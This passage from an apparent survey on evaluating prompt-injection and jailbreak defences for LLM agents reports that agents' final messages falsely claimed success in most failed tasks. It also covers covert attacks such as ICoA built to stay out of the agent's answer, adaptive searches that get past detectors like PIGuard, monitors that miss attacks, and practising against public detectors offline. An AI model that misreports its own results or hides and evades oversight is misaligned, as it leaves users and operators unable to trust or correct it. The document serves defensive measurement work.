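Agent Security Bench had a problem in its design as well as its scoring. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark added the attacker's tools to the set an agent had chosen for each step, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When GPT-4o could choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the ASR fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The lower figure comes from a new test, not a re-scoring of old runs, so the two figures describe different threats. The lower one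 is more relevant to an agent that picks its own tools, but the higher one may still be useful to a company whose product loads other people's tools automatically.

### Failures that look like defences

The third defect Shaw identifies inflates the false rejection rate, the share of harmless tasks that a defence wrongly stops. The audited program used one small set of emails, files and data for every scenario, so some harmless tasks asked for a file that did not exist. The program counted the resulting failures as false rejections. It even reported many false rejections for an agent that had no defence to stop a task. When Shaw re-scored 282 harmless runs, removing these failures lowered the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

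The correction seems incomplete. Shaw's program counts a false rejection whenever an agent fails to use all the tools a harmless task requires. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 terra has a false rejection rate of 7.7% with no defence and 11.5% when a second model reviews each tool call. The difference, two tasks out of 52, is a better estimate of the false rejections the defence causes, and it is small enough to be chance. The measure also checks tool names, so an agent that opens the wrong file can pass, the same weakness Shaw criticises in the scoring of attacks.

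An agent that can't act is also hard to attack. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten of Shaw's trivial tool-use tasks, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable rather than crediting it with a low ASR. A benchmark can also make a capable agent look unable to act. Gemma 4 12B appeared unable to use tools on the audited benchmark, with a false rejection rate of 100%, but it completed all ten tasks once the environment contained what they needed.

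Hesitation can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default instructions. They read the runs and saw that the model often put off unclear payments, so they told it to proceed without asking for clarification. They wanted the test to measure resistance to attacks rather than reluctance to pay anyone. The default result does count as security if the company intends to ship a product that asks before making unclear payments.

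*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) sent attacks on web applications through three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build. Between 38 and 40 of the 44 attacks still worked. The few failures came from execution errors, which also disrupted legitimate tasks, where the agents completed only 76% to 83% of their attempts. There was no sign that the agents lowered the attack success rate by recognising attacks.

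Flaws in a benchmark can also make an attack look more damaging than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrote information the user's task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attacker. AgentDojo also marked some completed tasks as failures because the agent had sent an extra message. After the researchers fixed both problems, the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

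### The model that went from 62.8% to 0%

The audited benchmark had reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In Shaw's corrected test, none of the 43 attacks worked. The model had read the source containing the injection in 41 of them, and it completed the legitimate task in 72% of the attack scenarios. Neither a failure to reach the payload nor an inability to do the work can therefore explain most of the failed attacks.

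The 62.8% may not all have been scoring error, because Shaw changed the attacks as well as the scoring. The old test mostly exposed the model to one crude payload, and the new one used 43 subtler ones. Llama may really have obeyed the crude payload in some of the original runs. Nobody can check this because the audited program saved only overall percentages (the fourth defect), without the tool calls, their details or the agent's answers.

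Shaw concludes only that the reported vulnerability does not appear in a valid test. The model may still be vulnerable to other attacks, especially ones developed against it. Even for attacks like those tested, zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 8%.

Because those records were missing, readers also could not see the other defects from the published results. Shaw's program saves the environment, every tool call, every decision by a defence and the final answer, so others can re-score a run later. Before a test starts, it checks that each payload is in a valid location that the agent will read while doing the user's task.

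The audit covers one benchmark, which Shaw doesn't name, and the same person found the faults and built the replacement. It uses five tools and 43 attack scenarios. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting a drop in ASR from 60% to 35% would take 62 scenarios for each defence. The audit is good evidence that these errors can be large, but it doesn't show how common they are. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found different faults in widely used benchmarks, which suggests that Shaw's example is not an isolated case.

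### Covert and overt success

Correcting all four defects gives a better estimate of how often attacks work, but does not show whether the victim would know that an attack had succeeded. Lee and colleagues address this by splitting successes into covert ones, which the agent's final answer does not disclose, and overt ones, which it does. Both rates are shares of all attack runs, so they add up to the ASR.

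AgentDojo's check determines whether the attack worked. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then reads the user's request, the attacker's goal and the final answer. It labels a successful attack as overt if, for example, the answer mentions an account number that only the attacker supplied or an action the user did not request. Doubtful cases count as covert.

Lee and colleagues ran each attack on 949 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. The table gives results for three attacks on LLaMA-3.3-70B, both with no defence and with a detector from the company ProtectAI that blocks suspicious tool results.

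| Attack | ASR | Covert rate | Overt rate | ASR with detector | Covert rate with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatInject | 32.14% | 2.63% | 29.51% | 0.74% | 0.21% |
| ICoA | 32.46% | 23.81% | 8.65% | 7.48% | 5.16% |
| Important message | 22.02% | 11.80% | 10.22% | 5.27% | 3.27% |

Lee and colleagues designed their own attack, ICoA, so that the agent's answer would not mention it. Without a defence, ICoA succeeds about as often as ChatInject, an earlier attack, but 226 of its 308 successes are covert, compared with 25 of ChatInject's 305. AgentDojo's standard "important message" attack has a much lower ASR than ChatInject but a covert rate more than four times as high.

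The pattern was even clearer on part of another benchmark, InjecAgent. ChatInject had the highest ASR, 45.96%, but none of its 250 successes were covert. ICoA had a lower ASR, 39.15%, but a covert rate of 29.60%. InjecAgent normally stops at the harmful tool call, so Lee and colleagues continued each run with simulated tool results to get a final answer.

The averages in the table combine settings with very different results. On this model, ICoA succeeded in 10.18% of office tasks, which make up 560 of the 949 cases, and 78.10% of tasks in the chat app Slack. The covert rates were 5.54% for office tasks and 66.67% for Slack tasks. The overall figure is therefore of little use to a company whose agent works mainly in a chat app.

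The detector cut ICoA's ASR from 32.46% to 7.48% and its covert rate from 23.81% to 5.16%, but the covert share of successes changed little, from 73% to 69%. Across the other three models, that share rose in some cases and fell in others. The detector made successful attacks much rarer, but those that still succeeded were not consistently easier for the user to spot.

When a detector blocks attacks before they succeed, as this one does, the ASR is also the undetected success rate. The covert rate of 5.16% is therefore the share of ICoA attempts that got past the detector and also did not show up in the answer. For ChatInject, the covert rate is two cases in 949.

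Lee and colleagues do not report how often the detector interrupts harmless work. Such interruptions could be common. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested AgentDojo's built-in detector with GPT-4o, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83% to 41%.

A different kind of defence, Task Shield, checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's request. With Task Shield, ChatInject had a slightly higher ASR than ICoA on LLaMA-3.3-70B (5.37% against 5.16%), but ChatInject's covert rate was 0.21%, against 4.11% for ICoA. A defender who looked only at ASR would probably treat the two attacks as equally serious.

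### What the covert rate captures

The covert rate depends on how a judge reads the answers, so Lee and colleagues also had a second model and two people label 500 successful attacks. GPT-4o labeled 198 as covert, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 214, and the people, who settled their disagreements by discussion, labeled 201. The counts were also close for each of the five attacks, with GPT-4o's always within one of the human count.

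Opposite errors can cancel out in these totals, so they don't show whether the labels matched case by case. The published counts are consistent with GPT-4o and the people disagreeing on anywhere from 3 to 253 of the 500 answers. The true number is probably near the low end, since the counts agree for attacks with very different covert rates, but the paper should have reported it. The rates for each attack are probably sound, but the reliability of an individual label is unknown.

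Even a perfect label would only show whether the information was in the answer. Unlike a real user, the judge knows the attacker's goal. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and the agent does so enthusiastically. The success counts as overt because the answer contains the recommendation, but most users would take it for ordinary travel advice.

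Covert success also differs from the earlier "stealth rate" in *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which is the share of tasks in which the attacker and the user both get what they want. An agent can satisfy both and still disclose the attack. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, LLaMA-3.3-70B correctly adds up a user's spending for the month, but first announces that it has changed the user's password. That attack is stealthy by *DoomArena*'s definition but overt by the later one. The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues required concealment for an attack to count as successful, so its ASR is closer to a covert rate than to the ASR in Lee and colleagues' table.

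Whether an attack stays hidden partly depends on how the agent reports its work. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks and found that the final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last. The attacker's task came last in 71% of overt successes, while in 68% of covert ones the agent had gone back to the user's task before answering. A product that listed every action the agent had taken might therefore turn many covert successes into overt ones without changing the ASR, though the study did not test this. The study also covered only single requests, and a user might notice the attack later in a longer conversation.

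An agent's own account of what it did is a weak safeguard. When Lia and Dipta's agents failed tasks in an environment with no planted hazards, their final messages claimed success 81% of the time on average.

The operator may have better evidence than the user. *AgentSpy* (2026) monitors what a coding agent does on the computer. In 25 test runs with malicious instructions, the agent carried them out 18 times, and the monitor raised no alert in the other seven. In every successful attack the monitor missed, a script added an attacker's address to a project's settings, but the agent never sent anything there.

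Network records can also reveal a leak that the agent's answer doesn't mention. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a small model with web pages containing instructions to send data to an attacker's server. The model contacted the server in almost 90% of attack runs and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. But the testers knew which server belonged to the attacker, while an operator would have to pick out that request from the agent's ordinary traffic.

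Victims may also find out later, for example when an unfamiliar payment appears on a bank statement. The covert rate does not account for this.

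## Tests of detectors at realistic false-alarm rates

Most published tests of detectors contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Mahmoud Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. Results from such tests don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise for each attack it catches when attacks are rare. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure how many attacks a detector catches when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare.

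### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen detectors that screen what an agent's tools return, such as an email or a list of bank transactions, before the agent reads it. Liu also tested two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same task. Each model received the user's request and one tool output, and had to answer whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

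Counting false alarms requires tool outputs that are known to be harmless. AgentDojo comes with a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, so Liu ran those calls without any model or attack and recorded 339 outputs from 97 tasks. The same method gave 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

Liu then planted attacks, replayed the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt had searched each output for the exact attack text. For one of the attacks, it labelled every injected output as harmless because AgentDojo had changed the line breaks.

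A third test used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo's harmless outputs. For the last three columns, Liu set the threshold separately on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless cases.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
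|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
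| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA, but at the same false-positive rate (FPR) it misses nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. At its default threshold it catches 73.1% of them, but it gives many harmless outputs equally high scores. For example, a short message confirming that the user's password had been updated scored 1.00, the maximum. Raising the threshold enough to stop flagging such messages therefore also stops it from flagging nearly every attack.

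The two language models did reasonably well on the agent benchmarks. Qwen detected 57.4% of attacks on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, and Llama detected 55.3% and 78.3%, respectively. The best dedicated detectors beat both and are much smaller, so they take less compute to run on every output.

The 1% threshold on AgentDojo is based on very little data. Its 585 harmless outputs appear to be 195 distinct outputs, each counted three times, once per attack type. One percent is therefore only one or two distinct outputs, and a single unusual one can move the threshold a long way. For Llama, the 95% interval around the 55.3% runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu also chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs as the test, which favours the detectors. Neither problem could explain the large gap between PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, but the order of detectors with similar rates is uncertain.

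### From false alarms to interrupted tasks

An agent usually reads several outputs during a task, and a detector can raise a false alarm on any of them. If the detector independently flags each harmless output with probability *f*, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, by the formula given earlier for repeated attempts.

AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average. ProtectAI-v1, an older detector, flagged 3.5% of outputs, so the formula implies that it would flag at least one output in about 12% of tasks. Liu measured 12.4%. Even an FPR of 1% per output would give an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 20 outputs.

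The formula is less accurate for detectors with many false alarms. It predicts that PIGuard would flag something in about 70% of tasks, but the actual share was 59.8%, because tasks differ in length and false alarms can cluster in the same task. Prompt-Guard-1 had a higher FPR per output than ProtectAI-v2 but interrupted fewer tasks, because the 108 outputs it flagged were in 52 tasks, while the 102 that ProtectAI-v2 flagged were in 67.

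Liu counts all these tasks as blocked, assuming that the product either drops a flagged output or stops and asks a person. That is probably too pessimistic for some products, since an agent may manage without the missing output, and a person may need only a few seconds to approve a password confirmation. In the tests of Argus described earlier, more than a quarter of harmless runs with one model raised an alert, but task completion fell by less than one percentage point. The share of tasks with a false alarm is better read as the share interrupted, and how many of those the agent can finish still needs to be tested.

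### What carries over to another benchmark

Buyers who can't test every detector themselves want a ranking from one benchmark to hold on another. Liu used Kendall's tau to measure how well rankings hold. Tau is 1 if every pair of detectors is in the same order on both benchmarks, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if as many pairs keep their order as reverse it.

For detection at a 1% FPR, tau between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so the order of detectors on one did not help predict their order on the other. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28, which means the two benchmarks ordered about 64% of detector pairs the same way. With only fifteen detectors, 0.28 could be due to chance, but a moderate relationship can't be ruled out either. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, which compares several kinds of detector, also finds that the best one changes with the test set.

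Rankings by FPR were more stable. Between the two agent benchmarks, tau was 0.67, or agreement on about 83% of pairs.

Training data explains much of the difference in detection. PIGuard's published training set includes 1,116 inputs built from BIPIA. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks outside that set, but these came from the same generator as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. Including the training attacks would have raised its score only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

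The τ-bench test allowed a more direct check, because its attacks came from a collection called InjecAgent. PIGuard's training set contained 53 of the 62 attacks in that collection, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with an attack it had seen and 55.8% of those with one it had not. Knowing the attack text gave it no advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. (Only nine attacks were new to it, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.)

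Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses containing planted instructions. Liu searched five of its training sources and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks, though the search could find only exact copies. Most developers of the other detectors do not publish their training data. Wolf Defender's developers report testing it on attacks taken from AgentDojo, so its high score on that benchmark may partly reflect earlier exposure to them.

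Liu does not establish why false alarms carry over better, but some of the experiments suggest a reason. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed its detection rate at the default threshold. Specifying to Sheltron that a text came from a tool cut its FPR on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. If the structure of tool outputs causes many of the false alarms, a detector that raises them on one agent benchmark will tend to raise them on another. Detection also depends on how the attack is worded and where it is placed, which differ more between benchmarks.

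The rates themselves can still differ greatly between benchmarks. Prismor flagged 6.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench, while Prompt-Guard-1's rate fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. Rates on ordinary text predict rates on agent outputs even less well. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A company can measure the FPR on its own agent's outputs fairly easily, since that test needs no attacks.

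### Precision when attacks are rare

In *PIDS-Bench*, Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim trained three detectors and compared them with four existing ones. Their best detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 on a test set in which about half the prompts were attacks. F1 combines precision with the detection rate and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Shire and Kim then calculated what share of alarms would be real if attacks were rarer:

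| Share of prompts that are attacks | Precision, DeBERTa detector | Precision, DistilBERT detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

These figures are projections calculated from the detectors' error rates with the precision formula given earlier, not results from real traffic. They imply that the DeBERTa detector had an FPR of about 1.3% on the test's ordinary prompts, which GPT-4o mini had paraphrased from public collections.

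The FPR was much higher on harmless prompts about security, instructions or how models behave. Shire and Kim took 872 such prompts from public collections, and the DeBERTa detector flagged 31.4% of them. They deliberately chose difficult prompts and warn against treating the result as the FPR of a real product. But if 5% of a product's harmless prompts were of this kind, and a help desk for programmers could easily have more, precision at one attack in 1,000 prompts would fall from 7.0% to about 3.4%.

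A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim found no threshold at which any of their three detectors kept its F1 score at 0.95 or above and flagged no more than 10% of the 872 prompts. The lowest rate the DeBERTa detector could reach while meeting the F1 requirement averaged 22.6% over five training runs.

They also retrained it with 419 additional harmless prompts about security. The false-alarm rate on similar prompts written for the benchmark fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the rate on the 872 prompts from public collections fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. As with PIGuard, training helped on inputs that resembled the training data and did little elsewhere, so a developer who tested only on similar inputs would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

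Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that read the full record of an agent's run after it ends, using AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs. One detector is a simple statistical model that uses which tools the agent called and ten other features, such as the number of calls. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data. On new runs, it flagged 77.1% of the hijacked ones and 19.2% of the others.

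If 2% of 1,000 sessions are hijacked, the detector flags about 15 of the 20 hijacked sessions and about 188 of the other 980. An analyst would therefore see about 12 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6%.

That figure depends heavily on which harmless runs are in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the deliberately hard ones in AgentDrift. If 2% of runs were attacks, precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only hard ones. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend describing the harmless runs behind every precision figure and reporting the FPR for each kind.

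### What AUROC leaves out

The detector that raised 12 false alerts for each true one had an AUROC of 0.879. Many readers would take that for a good result, since random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But the ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (TPR) against the FPR at every threshold, so the area under it gives as much weight to detection at FPRs between 60% and 70%, which are too high for any product, as to detection at FPRs below 10%. Two detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore have very different precision. Another detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues had a slightly higher AUROC (0.936) but three times the precision at a 2% attack rate (23.8%), although it caught fewer of the hijacked runs.

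A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a strict threshold. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless prompt, is then 0.92. But any threshold with an FPR of 5% lies above all the attacks, so the detector misses every one. Raising the FPR to just over 8% would catch them all.

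Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found cases very close to this in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four jailbreak detectors that examine signals inside the protected model, such as its hidden states, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacks from 12 families. On Llama 3, the detector MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one attack family but caught only one of that family's 500 prompts at a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5%. On Llama 2, MTK's detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR increased from 5.4% to 7.6%.

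A buyer who relied on AUROC could also choose the wrong detector. MTK on Llama 3 had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught an average of only 17.4% of attacks at a target FPR of 1%. A simpler detector on the same model had a lower AUROC, 0.938, but caught 41.6%, the best result at this target for any of the four detectors on any model.

These results also depend on which prompts are used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues first set it with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for an FPR of 5%. When they applied MTK's threshold to prompts from real chatbot users, the FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

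On Llama 2, MTK with the Dolly threshold caught 96.5% of attacks on average, but its FPR on real users' prompts was 23.6%. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead lowered the FPR to 5.4% and average detection to 57.0%. A developer who used only Dolly would have measured a detection rate above 90% at an FPR near 5%, but neither threshold achieved both when the FPR was measured on real users' prompts.

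### No false alarms in 485 runs

AgentShield, the system with fake tools and fake credentials, had the best false-alarm result of any detector discussed here that also caught most successful attacks. Rassul and Rashid ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks five times each with GPT-4o-mini and no attacks, and AgentShield raised no alarms in the 485 runs. They calculate that the true false-positive rate is at most 0.79%, with 95% confidence.

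That limit assumes the runs are independent, but each task appears five times. An agent that used a tool correctly in the first run will probably do so again. The same calculation using only the 97 different tasks gives an upper limit of 3.8%.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.79% would be too high for some uses. If one session in 1,000 contained a successful attack and AgentShield caught 90.7% of those, about nine in ten alarms would be false. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would require testing AgentShield on several thousand different harmless sessions.

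The false-alarm result probably depends on the setting too. Most of AgentShield's alarms came from checking the agent's actions against lists of approved values, such as known bank accounts. A benchmark has a fixed set of accounts, but a real user sometimes has to pay someone new, which could trigger a false alarm. The fake tools are less likely to cause false alarms, because no ordinary task requires a tool for exporting all user data. Rassul and Rashid did not run the false-alarm test on their other three models.

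They also tested two detectors that read text, using attacks and harmless prompts in three languages. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 2.1% of the harmless prompts in English, 75.0% in Arabic and 97.5% in Kurdish. Prompt-Guard-2 flagged no harmless prompts in any language but caught only about 1% of the attacks, compared with the 69.4% that Liu reported on AgentDojo. The two results don't conflict, because the attacks and thresholds differed, but a buyer's impression of the product would depend heavily on which one they read.

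### Whether the flagged attacks would have worked

*PIDS-Bench*, *Beyond AUROC* and Liu's study all test how detectors classify texts, and none of them connects a detector's flag to what a model did next. The 17.8% of AgentDojo's attacks that Horizon-Labs missed, for instance, could include all of the attacks that work or none of them. *PIDS-Bench* defines a successful attack as one that gets past the detector, and Shire and Kim deliberately leave out what happens after detection.

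An overall detection rate also counts all missed attacks equally, whatever harm they could do. The BIPIA attacks that were hardest for Liu's detectors ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these and the next best detector caught 39%. Missing one may only waste the user's time, but missing a request to send money could be costly.

Tehabsim and colleagues tried to measure harm by checking 40 answers that the HarmBench classifier had labelled harmful. Only three met their stricter test of giving help that someone could act on, so they report how many attack prompts were detected and make no claim about harm prevented.

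Abbasi and colleagues connected flags to outcomes using recorded AgentDojo runs by five commercial models. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker reached the goal, so they could sort the runs into 2,294 successful hijacks, 4,987 failed attacks and 392 harmless runs. At least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful hijacks, 94.7% of the failed attacks and none of the harmless runs. A rule that searched for these phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998 for separating successful hijacks from harmless runs, but it would also flag nearly every failed attack.

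They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the text the agent read, and asks whether each action serves a goal the user did not set. The table shows how often it flagged each kind of run with two models.

| Model used by the monitor | Successful hijacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision if 2% of sessions are hijacked |
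|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 21.2% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The Llama and Claude versions catch almost the same share of successful hijacks, and the Claude version raises far fewer false alarms. Their undetected success rates are also close, at 3.2% and 3.7% of all attacks. But over all attacks, successful or not, the Llama version has a detection rate of about 43% and the Claude version about 32%, so a buyer comparing only those two rates would prefer the Llama version.

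The Claude version's advantage did not hold on AgentDrift, where it flagged 31.3% of the runs without a hijack. At a 2% attack rate, that would reduce its precision to 5.4%. One version of GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the successful AgentDojo hijacks, so the results may not apply to other agents. Abbasi and colleagues score only finished sessions, so every true alert in their study comes too late to stop the hijack.

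Rassul and Rashid also report detection among successful attacks, but their conflicting counts of those successes, described earlier, make the rate less certain.

For jailbreaks, *Breaking the Assumptions* audits six defences on six open models and links alarms to attack outcomes. The attacks were fluent, ordinary-looking requests from public sources. One defence, a perplexity filter that looks for unusual text, flagged none of the 100 prompts at any of five thresholds. Even so, the ASR on Phi-4 was 24% without the filter and 11% with it. Because the filter flagged nothing, the 13-point difference must have another cause, such as random variation between runs. The four other defences against single prompts changed the average ASR by less than three points in either direction, so those changes may mean little.

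The sixth defence monitors a whole conversation and is meant to stop it before harm occurs. The auditors tested it in 6,000 conversations that each spread a harmful goal over four messages. Attackers succeeded in 42.1% of conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of those successful attacks. About 37% of all conversations therefore ended in a jailbreak with no alarm. The monitor's published design does not specify how to combine evidence across messages, so the auditors chose a standard statistical rule. Another rule might catch more attacks.

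## Adaptive attacks and public competitions

Most of the detector tests described so far used attack texts written before the test began. A real attacker can study the defence, see what fails and try something else. Researchers imitate this with programs that revise an attack after each failure, and with public competitions that pay people to break a system.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

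*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original tests, but the new attacks reached ASRs above 90% against most of the twelve.

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, and four put a separate detector before or after the model. The last two run a hidden check that an injection should disturb. For each defence, the team chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work. Against agents, this was usually an automated search in which one language model proposed attack texts and another scored the results to improve later proposals. When the defence was a detector, the search also received the detector's score and verdict on each attempt.

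The search could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a scenario counted as a success if at least one attack worked. The table shows the results for the four detectors, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model.

| Detector | User tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
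| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard shows most clearly why a fixed attack is a poor test. It stopped every fixed attack, but the search got past it in 71% of scenarios. The other three detectors already let many of the fixed attacks through on this model.

These detectors block what they flag, so the attack that worked in a scenario raised no alarm, though earlier attempts may have raised dozens. The study doesn't report how many, so its ASRs measure how often a persistent attacker eventually gets an attack past the detector, but not how often the defender would have been warned first.

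Nasr and colleagues write that the detectors could not catch many of these attacks without a much higher false-positive rate (FPR), and that their FPR is already higher than that of other defences. The results they cite for this report only the share of user tasks completed, not FPRs. That share falls by 35 percentage points with Protect AI or PIGuard and by only 2 with PromptGuard. This fits Liu's measurements on AgentDojo, where Protect AI's detector and PIGuard raised false alarms in most harmless tasks and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 in about 2%. But task completion can't be converted into an FPR, because an agent can finish a task despite a false alarm or fail it for another reason.

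Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", because they mostly kept each defence's original benchmark and chose a different attack for each. Even the four detectors, which share a benchmark, are hard to rank. Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged as attacks some of the secrets that the attacker wanted, and removed them, so the team left those scenarios out of the detector's ASR. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, the ASR was 81% with this detector and 75% with no defence. The missing scenarios or luck in the search could explain the difference, so it is little evidence that the detector helps attackers.

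The study also found that automatic judges can be fooled. A program that searches for high scores will sometimes find texts that score well without achieving the attacker's goal. In the attack on StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in data, the attacking model learned to raise its score by exploiting language models' tendency to continue repeated text. The higher scores were not evidence about the defence, so the team checked all its successful attacks by hand.

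### How much effort should count

The budget of 800 queries is deliberately generous. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers commonly make this assumption so that a defence doesn't look strong only because the attacker was weak. On this view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours isn't secure in the way that good encryption is.

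In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a competition with detectors switched on and argue for also reporting how much effort attackers needed. They write that two defences differ meaningfully when one takes far more attempts to beat, even if equal shares of teams eventually beat both. Most real attackers have limited time and money, and some will give up or choose an easier target.

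The two positions differ less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues publish median query counts, leave the question of what resources strong attacks need to future research, and accept that detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. They object to calling a defence robust just because a weak attacker failed.

A defender is much better off if the attacker has to practise on the live system, where failed attempts can raise alarms. Suppose an attack on PIGuard takes 46 attempts, the median in the table, and each of the first 45 has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that gets the attacker locked out. Fewer than 1% of attackers would reach the 46th attempt. With a 1% chance per attempt, 64% would.

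But an attacker may be able to practise elsewhere. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all public, so anyone can run a private copy without the defender seeing its alarms. The defender then needs to know how often a finished attack works on first use against the real system. Dziemian and colleagues provide partial evidence from rerunning attacks that had succeeded in their competition. Attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time, though no detector was in place.

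Query counts are also a poor measure of effort when people are compared with programs. Nasr and colleagues held their own competition, in which people attacked 29 of the same scenarios as the automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of these within 800 queries. The participants together broke all 29, and the best of those who tried every scenario broke 75%. However, a person's attempt takes much longer than a program's, and the participants had many independent starts while the search had one. Reporting time and money alongside queries would make such comparisons fairer.

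### A protocol for defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL that plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues propose a test for these and other defences that enforce a policy outside the model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). They note that most of the evidence for such defences comes from fixed attacks, which had also made the twelve defences look strong.

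Under their protocol, published in June 2026, the attacker knows the policy and adapts to it. The tester reports the attack success rate, how much of the undefended agent's utility remains, how often the system asks the user to approve an action, and how much extra computation it needs. Approval requests matter because users who see too many may stop reading them. The protocol doesn't ask for an alarm rate, although a system that blocks forbidden tool calls could easily log those calls.

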